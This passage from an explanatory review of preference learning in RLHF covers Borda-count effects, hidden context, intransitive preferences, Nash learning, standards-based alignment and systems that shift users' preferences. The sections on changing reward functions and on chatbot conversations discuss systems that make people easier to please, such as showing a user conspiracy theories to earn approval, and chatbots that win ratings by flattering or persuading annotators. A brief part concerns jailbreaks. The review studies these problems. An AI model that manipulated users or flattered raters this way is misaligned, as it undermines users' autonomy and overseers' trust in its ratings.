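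The cafeteria's director can see which display Joe faced, but a learner often can't see what made someone answer differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects feedback but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as Ann's unsettled stomach or an annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

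This happens because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score raises an answer's predicted chance of beating each opponent, so the answers with the most wins must get the highest scores.

The Borda winner can differ from the answer with the highest average utility. Suppose annotators compare a long summary, a short one, and a copy of the short one with typos added. Each annotator always picks the summary that has higher utility for her.

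| | Long | Short | Short with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 60% who like detail | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the 40% who like brevity | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average utility | **3.0** | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | **70%** | 20% |

The long summary has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60 to 40. But the short one wins more comparisons overall because everyone picks it over its misspelled copy, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first. The model's best-fitting scores predict that annotators will choose the short summary over the long one 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

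The ranking also depends on which answers the developer sampled. In this example, the long summary would come first if the misspelled version made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO has the same problem, even with unlimited data. They estimated how much different groups of Americans valued each possible answer to 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so these figures are possibilities under the model and don't measure how often this happens in RLHF.

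Annotators can also gain by lying. If those who like detail claimed to prefer the misspelled summary to the clean short one, the short summary would win only 40% of its comparisons and the misspelled one 50%. The long summary would still win 60%, so it would come first.

Borda count mostly ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the money. Maximising average utility would protect these students, but it would also let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

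A learner with only anonymous comparisons can't switch to average utility anyway. If the annotators who like detail valued the long summary at 1.5 instead of 5, they would make the same choices, but its average utility would fall to 0.9, half the short summary's.

### What knowing the annotators adds

If each annotator makes Bradley–Terry errors, one annotator's errors would show how strongly she prefers one answer to another, but anonymous choices from many annotators still don't reveal their average preference. Shirali and colleagues therefore study what a developer could learn from knowing who made each choice. If the data links pairs of comparisons by the same annotator, the developer can estimate how much preferences vary between people and partly correct DPO for that variation.

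A developer can find the policy that maximises average utility if every type of annotator labels every pair. Suppose A is worth 3 more than B to one type and 1 less to another. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing A are e³ to 1 for the first type and e⁻¹ to 1 for the second. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are the product of these, e² to 1. The exponent is the sum of the two utility gaps, so the developer can use the pairs on which both types agree to work out which answer has the higher average utility.

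The drawback is that the two types would agree only 29% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that finds the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively, their loss raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training of the chatbot. A developer who wants to use the comparisons on which the types disagree can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more computing and storage.

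All of this assumes that the types are equally error-prone. If one type simply chooses more carefully, its preferences will look stronger and count for more.

Another remedy is to collect richer feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that pairwise choices can be insufficient when people differ in ways the learner can't see, and that richer feedback, such as comparisons of three answers, can help. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same would happen in a population where half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so pairwise choices can't distinguish the two populations. Asking people to pick their favourite of the three would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population would pick B and nobody in the second would pick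 A.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Instead of correcting the average, Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

This is Thurstone's law with independent errors and a separate spread for each answer. A wide spread suggests that people judge the answer very differently depending on something missing from the model's input. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed utility levels.

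They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't show which instruction applied. In the first version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the model trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both, so the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

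A developer can use the spread to make a chatbot more cautious, for example by ranking answers by their 1st percentile instead of their mean. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Because these answers are harmful but often helpful to the person asking, they tend to get a high mean and a wide spread. Suppose a jailbroken answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The refusal ranks higher because its 1st percentile is about 0.3, compared with −2.7 for the jailbroken answer.

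| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (fixed levels), ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (fixed levels), ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last column covers ordinary, harmless prompts. Ranking by the 1st percentile more than halved the preference for jailbroken answers without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The version with means and standard deviations reduced that preference less, from 30.5% to 20.3%.

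This kind of caution is better suited to handling jailbreaks than to deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. If mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for 80% of students and 10 for the rest, and leaving it out has a utility of 0, then mentioning it has the higher average utility, at 1.2. But its 1st-percentile utility is −1, so a chatbot that chooses the option with the highest 1st percentile would leave it out.

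The method also assumes that the utilities of the two answers being compared are independent, even though the same person judges both. In the summary example, everyone prefers the clean short summary to its misspelled copy. But if the utilities in the table were drawn independently (1 or 3 for the clean version, 0 or 2 for the copy), the clean version would win only 76% of the time.

### Evidence that preferences run in circles

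The methods so far still give each answer a utility in any given context. Tversky's 1969 experiment was meant to show that even one person's preferences can be intransitive. One of his sets of gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, in four steps that each lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1 in 24. Someone who ignores such small differences in chance will choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles. When she compares the first gamble with the last, the difference in chance is too big to ignore, and she may pick the last. Her choices then form a cycle, even though she followed a sensible rule without error.

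Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that intransitive people are rare, since a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices of seven of Tversky's eight participants. But such a mixture can itself produce majority choices that run in a circle, as it did for Jim's adviser, so a learner may still see circular choices from someone whose rankings are all transitive.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more recent evidence for intransitivity from Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022). They extended the response-time test that works for any noise distribution and applied it to people whose choices were cyclic. In the cases where the test could establish all the preferences involved, fewer than a fifth were truly intransitive. Some people do seem to have intransitive preferences, but most apparent cycles come from noise.

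Groups produce circles much more easily. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people each have a transitive ranking of three answers. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, so two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score, as it did for the adviser's three meeting places and as it would for three answers that nobody could tell apart.

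How often this happens in RLHF is hard to know, because annotators rarely compare all three pairs among three answers.

### Models that score pairs

A *general preference model* can represent circular preferences because it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that represents each answer as a point in a space with an even number of dimensions. In the simplest case, every answer is a point on a circle, and the score for A against B is a constant times the sine of the angle from B to A. The logistic function turns this score into the probability that A is preferred to B.

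If the three answers are 120 degrees apart and the constant is 0.8, each score is 0.8 × sin 120°, or about 0.69, which gives the two-thirds in the example. If all the answers lie within half of the circle, the model produces an ordinary transitive ranking. More dimensions add more circles, so the model can represent answers that beat each other for different reasons.

Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced this model in 2024 and reported that it beat Bradley–Terry by up to 5.6 percentage points on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each pair in that test has one answer marked as better, so the gain probably comes more from the model's flexibility than from cycles in people's preferences.

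### Training a chatbot to win comparisons

If answers don't have individual scores, a developer can't train a chatbot to produce the highest-scoring one. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback*. Two chatbots answer the same prompt, and training rewards each for giving the answer that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither chatbot can win more often by changing how it answers. A chatbot at this equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, counting ties as half a win.

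In the summary example, the equilibrium is to write the long summary every time, because it beats the other two. Adding misspelled copies of the short one doesn't change the equilibrium.

When no answer beats all the others, the chatbot has to vary its answers. Suppose annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. At equilibrium, the chatbot gives A and B one-sixth of the time each and C two-thirds of the time. Bradley–Terry would rank A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, but a chatbot that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C 60% of the time.

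When a circle of preferences comes from hidden context, finding out the context is better than choosing at random. An equilibrium assistant booking meetings for Jim's adviser would choose each of the three places a third of the time, so she would get the nearest one on a third of her days. Booking the library every time would do just as well. An assistant that asked which day it was could book the nearest place every time.

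The equilibrium also disadvantages minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the chatbot gives that answer every time, so it still wouldn't mention the Pell Grant. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims to reflect each group's share of the population instead.

In practice, developers also penalise both chatbots for drifting too far from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives the contest a single solution. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same penalised contest to diffusion models, which generate images.

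Other recent work changes the contest between chatbots. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot against several opponents at once, because a single opponent may not reflect the full range of preferences. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the chatbots answer in turn, and the second sees the first one's answer and tries to improve on it. When preferences form a circle, the second can always find an answer that most annotators prefer to the first one's, without randomising. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) drops the contest and treats the comparisons as a network of answers, with links weighted by how often one answer beats the other.

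*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a circular part. In the example with A, B and C, the winning margins above 50% are 40, 10 and 10 points around the circle. Their average, 20, is the circular part. Subtracting it leaves 20, −10 and −10, which fits the ranking A, C, B. That is also the Borda ranking, so Bradley–Terry keeps the transitive part and discards the circular part.

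Benchmark results don't yet show that any gains come from handling circular preferences. INPO, a Nash method published in 2025, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with a version of Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues assumed a single utility and reached 44.1% with another version of the same model. The starting models and training data differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A clearer test would be to collect all the comparisons within many sets of three answers, find the circular preferences that persist when the comparisons are repeated, and check whether Nash-trained chatbots do better specifically on those prompts.

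### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Annotators in RLHF usually answer questions such as which response follows the instructions better or does less harm, so their choices are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already aligns chatbots with standards, even though its developers describe it as alignment with preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this interpretation. On this view, the annotator has no "true reward function" in their head for the reward model to recover.

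They propose that an AI system should meet explicit standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. They suggest that a good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, accepts that some options can't be compared, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. Such an assistant could tell Joe about the cake and the fruit and let him decide. It would still learn what he tends to like, but it wouldn't need to establish which snack he truly prefers.

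A single reward function is still useful for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so one score can represent their judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat a score learned in one context as a guide to what someone wants in general.

The standard also determines whose feedback should count. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, and a method that adds up their preferences would produce one. A negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto. It could also give more weight to judgements of harm from the people most likely to be harmed.

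Feedback can still be inconsistent when the target is a negotiated standard instead of a person's preferences. Annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative disagree about the standard with those who take it to mean emotionally supportive, and more labels won't settle who is right. But people can discuss a standard, write it down and check labels against it, which they can't do with a preference in someone's head. The negotiators do have to settle questions that researchers using preference learning would try to answer from data, and any written standard will leave some cases open.

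Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but don't trust negotiation to find a better one. Negotiators with bad values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for example, they might accept an assistant that helps arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead set a fixed floor that requires an AI system to be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem while remaining factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. People's differing values would guide the system only above that floor.

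The floor has one clear advantage for a learner, because forecasting scores can measure accuracy without anyone's preferences. Raters' approval is a poor measure of accuracy, since raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. But preferences still matter in two ways. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's own goal, which the assistant still has to infer. They also defend the floor as "what humans aspire to when reflecting" on the AI they would want, which is a claim about what people would endorse on informed reflection. Someone who doubts that such reflection leads to one answer has the same reason to doubt this defence.

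## Preferences that change over time or under influence

A film service asks Ann how much she would enjoy a thriller tonight. She answers 40 out of 100 in January and 75 in June. Her taste may have changed. She may have watched a few thrillers and discovered that she had liked them all along. Or she may be using the scale more generously, so that 75 now means what 40 used to mean.

If Ann's taste changed, each answer was right when she gave it. If she learned something, the January answer was a mistake, and she would have been better off if the service had ignored it. If only her use of the scale changed, the service has no reason to recommend different films. The two answers alone don't show which of these happened, but other observations could.

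| Observation | Her taste changed | She learned what she liked | Her standard shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices between thrillers and dramas | Change | Change | Stay the same |
| Her score for a comedy she knows well | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises too |
| Her enjoyment just after watching each thriller | Grows | High from the first one | Same enjoyment, higher scores |
| In June, her score for how much she would have enjoyed a thriller in January | About 40 | About 75 | About 75 |

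The method in the last row comes from research on questionnaires. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues introduced it in 1979 to explain a puzzling result from a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants now judged themselves by a different standard. They proposed asking people to rate themselves after the programme and then, immediately afterwards, to rate how they had been at the start. People then use the same standard for both ratings, so the difference should reflect real change. However, the method relies on memory, and people who believe a programme worked may remember their earlier selves as worse than they were.

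When people's standards for rating themselves shift, their ratings can hide real improvement. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of 155 patients whose self-ratings after treatment overstated how depressed they still were. The shift was larger after psychotherapy than after medication. But a study of 320 adolescents found a shift in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a single correction.

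Health researchers also use "response shift" to mean a change in how much each part of life matters to a person, or in what the person takes "quality of life" to mean, as *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* explains. A change in what matters to someone is much closer to a changed preference than to a measurement problem. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that a common statistical method can confuse such a change with an uneven shift in how people use the scale.

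### People who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help someone who doesn't yet know what she likes. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts, and must balance trying them out against playing the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, but the robot decides which to pull. She sees the payout, while the robot sees only her requests.

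If the person already knows the best arm and requests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long they play. If there are two arms and she requests the better one 60% of the time, the limit is about 50 times the difference between their average payouts.

The same robot can fail badly if Ann is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that dramas please her half the time. Thrillers would please her 80% of the time, but the first one she tries disappoints her. If she always requests the genre with the best record so far, she never asks for a thriller again. The robot then receives only requests for dramas and becomes increasingly certain that she prefers them. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot paired with such a person can keep choosing the worse option forever.

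The robot can fix this by putting on every genre occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise following her most common request. If she most often requests the genre with the best record, the share of bad choices then falls to zero. But the robot must override some of her requests to do this, so it influences her in order to find out what she likes.

People who learn badly can be easy to help. Someone who repeats a choice that pleased her and switches after one that didn't will keep returning to bad options. But a robot assisting her can infer from each request whether the last choice pleased her, so it can keep a full record and make the best use of it. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot assisting this strategy earned 3.5 fewer payouts than always choosing the best option would have, while the best unassisted strategy earned 3.2 fewer.

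Assuming that a learner already knows what she likes was often worse than not helping her. For a simulated person who usually picked the arm with the best record, a robot with the right model of how she learned added 2.1 payouts over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed she already knew the best arm reduced her payouts by 4.0. A robot that assumed this kind of learner also helped three other kinds of imperfect learner, so the model of how someone learns doesn't always have to be exact. The learners were all simple programs, and people may learn quite differently.

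### What an observer can recover from a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who can watch a learner but not intervene. They first assume that the learner has *vanishing regret*, meaning her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. This assumption covers many ways of learning, but it lets the observer infer little about her preferences.

Suppose she always picks the first of several options. She has no regret if that option is worth 1 and the others 0, or if all the options are equally good. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of her rewards must be far off in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

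The observer can still learn what to do for her. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it always copies her previous choice, its total loss after T choices is at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is the upper bound on her own regret. In a task with several situations, it copies her last choice in each one, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T). This is enough for an assistant whose circumstances stay the same, but if her favourite option disappears, the assistant doesn't know which of the remaining options she would prefer.

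The observer can recover more if her choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply it, with reliability β, to her current estimates of the rewards, and assume that these approach the true ones. The observer measures how often she has picked each option and works backwards to the rewards that would produce those frequencies. With probability 1 − ε, after t of T choices, the error in every reward is at most

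(1/κ) · [(2/β) · √(2 ln(2nT/ε) / t) + f(t)/t]

Here n is the number of options, and κ is the smallest probability of any option, whether in her choices so far or in the choices she would make if she knew the true rewards. The function f(t) is now an upper bound on the sum of the errors in her estimates over the first t choices. The first term comes from the randomness of her choices and the second from her mistakes while learning. Both shrink as t grows, as long as f(t) grows more slowly than t.

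Suppose Ann would pick thrillers over dramas 75% of the time once she knew her own tastes, with β = 1. If the two rewards add up to zero, they are 0.55 and −0.55. If f(t) is √t, then after 10,000 choices the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.46, which is just small enough to establish that she prefers thrillers. Her learning accounts for only 0.04 of that bound. The observer also has to know β and to have seen her pick every option at least once. If she rarely picks an option, κ is small and the bound is very loose. The guarantee allows for Ann discovering her tastes, but it assumes the true rewards stay fixed, so it doesn't apply if her tastes change.

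### Standards that drift during a task

People who score a program while it learns may expect more of it as it improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who watched programs learn three video games and continuously scored the programs between −1 and 1. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical moments that were far apart in time. Ji and Chen suggest that raters reward exploration at first but penalise it once they expect the program to head for its goal.

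Suppose a rater gives 0.2 for standing still and 0.6 for exploring in the first few minutes, then later gives −0.1 for exploring and 0.4 for heading towards the treasure. If three-quarters of the exploring clips come from the later period, exploring averages about 0.08, and a model trained on the raw scores would rank it below standing still. But the rater has only become stricter, and her scores in both periods fit one ranking: heading towards the treasure, then exploring, then standing still.

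Ji and Chen compare scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds, and treat two clips as equally good if their scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. They train a separate Bradley–Terry model on each rater's comparisons. In a second version, the label for each comparison is the share of votes from all 50 models.

With the 15 raters who scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual models trained better players than a model of the raw scores did in all three games. With all 50 raters, the individual models did slightly worse in one game. Voting worked best in both groups, and in the two harder games it beat rewards that experts had designed. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the 5% margin.

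The windows correct for a rater's rising standards, but not for a change in her preferences. If she came to prefer standing still to exploring, her early and late comparisons would contradict each other. The evidence for drift is also indirect, because random scoring would give similar clips different scores. Showing raters the same clips at the start and end of a session would distinguish drift from random scoring, since drift should move most scores in the same direction.

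### Systems that make people easier to please

A system that learns from people's approval can raise its score by changing what they approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this with a reward function that depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, which can change the reward the same action earns later.

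In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it +100 each time. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system runs for ten days.

| Whose judgement counts | Score for ten days of conspiracy theories | What the system does | Main cost |
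|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Shows them | It gains by making him easier to please |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | Does nothing | It locks in his initial views |
| Bob as he ends up | 1,000 | Shows them | It ignores every objection he had before he changed |
| Every Bob he could become | −1,000 for one, 1,000 for the other | Does nothing | It rules out most changes, including good ones |

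The first standard resembles a recommender system that maximises clicks over time. The third resembles ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering or persuading them.

Relying on Bob's initial judgement works only if he starts out in a good state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will try to keep him that way. Relying on initial judgement can also lead a system to change people in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

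Unanimity avoids this by requiring that every self the person could become finds the system at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one where no alternative would make one self better off without making another worse off. This protects the person strongly, but in Bob's case it leaves the system with nothing to do.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether that is the right result. Suppose the system nags Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and later loves. The rewards could be identical, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or forbids too much. One standard uses a single privileged set of values, such as idealised preferences, but someone still has to choose that set.

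Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A system that planned no more than two days ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and erodes users' trust in the service only later, so a short-sighted system would choose it and a far-sighted one might not.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total. This would slow Bob's conversion without blocking every improvement. But if the system measures preferences by how likely a person is to make each choice, the limit would also restrict Ann's discovery that she likes thrillers.

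### Evidence from conversations with chatbots

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI system changes whom people want to talk to. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then were randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose a chatbot for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

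In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. They answered separate questions about whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human for discussing personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the topic they were randomly assigned.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before / after | Would choose a human: before / after |
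|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% / 43.2% | 82.6% / 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% / 34.4% | 80.5% / 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% / 19.0% | 83.1% / 81.6% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the conversations caused these shifts, but it doesn't show that people's underlying preferences changed. After talking with the chatbot for five minutes, people who had wanted a human rated its emotional support as highly as people who had wanted a chatbot rated it beforehand. People who had wanted a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. Both groups may have wanted support all along and learned from the conversations who provided it.

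Researchers could test this by measuring people's beliefs about both partners before and after. If the original link between beliefs and choices fully predicted the new choices, learning would be enough to explain the shift. Shi and colleagues asked people afterwards only about the partner they had talked to, so their data allow only part of this test.

A short conversation may also mislead people about the long term. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week study with 12 sessions. If flattering chatbots make human company less satisfying, people could come to prefer the chatbots even if the chatbots don't improve. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot, found it more useful and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, whichever version they used. These results don't show that developers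 trained the systems to have this effect, but a system trained on later approval would be rewarded for it.

### Training people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to change people's answers to fit a preference model, whereas developers usually change the model to fit the answers. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point per move and gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

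Suppose one clip shows three moves that pick up a coin but lead away from the goal, and another shows three moves straight towards the goal. The first clip earns −2 points and the second −3. The preference model usually used in RLHF, *partial return*, adds up the points in each clip and predicts that people prefer the first. The *regret* model measures how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions and predicts that they prefer the second.

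Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people's preferences to follow a chosen preference model. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

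| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return | Moved answers towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it, then testing on a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant effect |

Rewards inferred from trained people usually led to better driving than rewards inferred from untrained people. One exception was teaching partial return, which made the inferred reward worse even though people's answers fitted the model better. In a version of the game with random teleports, changing the question to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead.

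Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express their rewards, not the rewards themselves. This is easy to accept in their experiments, because they gave every participant the point values and could check the learned rewards against them. A person judging chatbot answers has no such point values. If she has no settled view, training her to apply a rule may give her one. Her answers would then fit the model because the developer's training created the preference that the model was supposed to discover.

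Training can still be legitimate when it helps people express what they already want, much as explaining a pricing procedure helped people avoid mistakes when selling mugs. To check whether training has changed what people want, researchers could train two similar groups to follow different models and learn a reward from each group's answers. If the training changed only how people expressed their preferences, the two rewards should lead to much the same behaviour, and both groups should approve of it. If each group approved only of the behaviour learned from its own answers, the training would probably have changed what people wanted.
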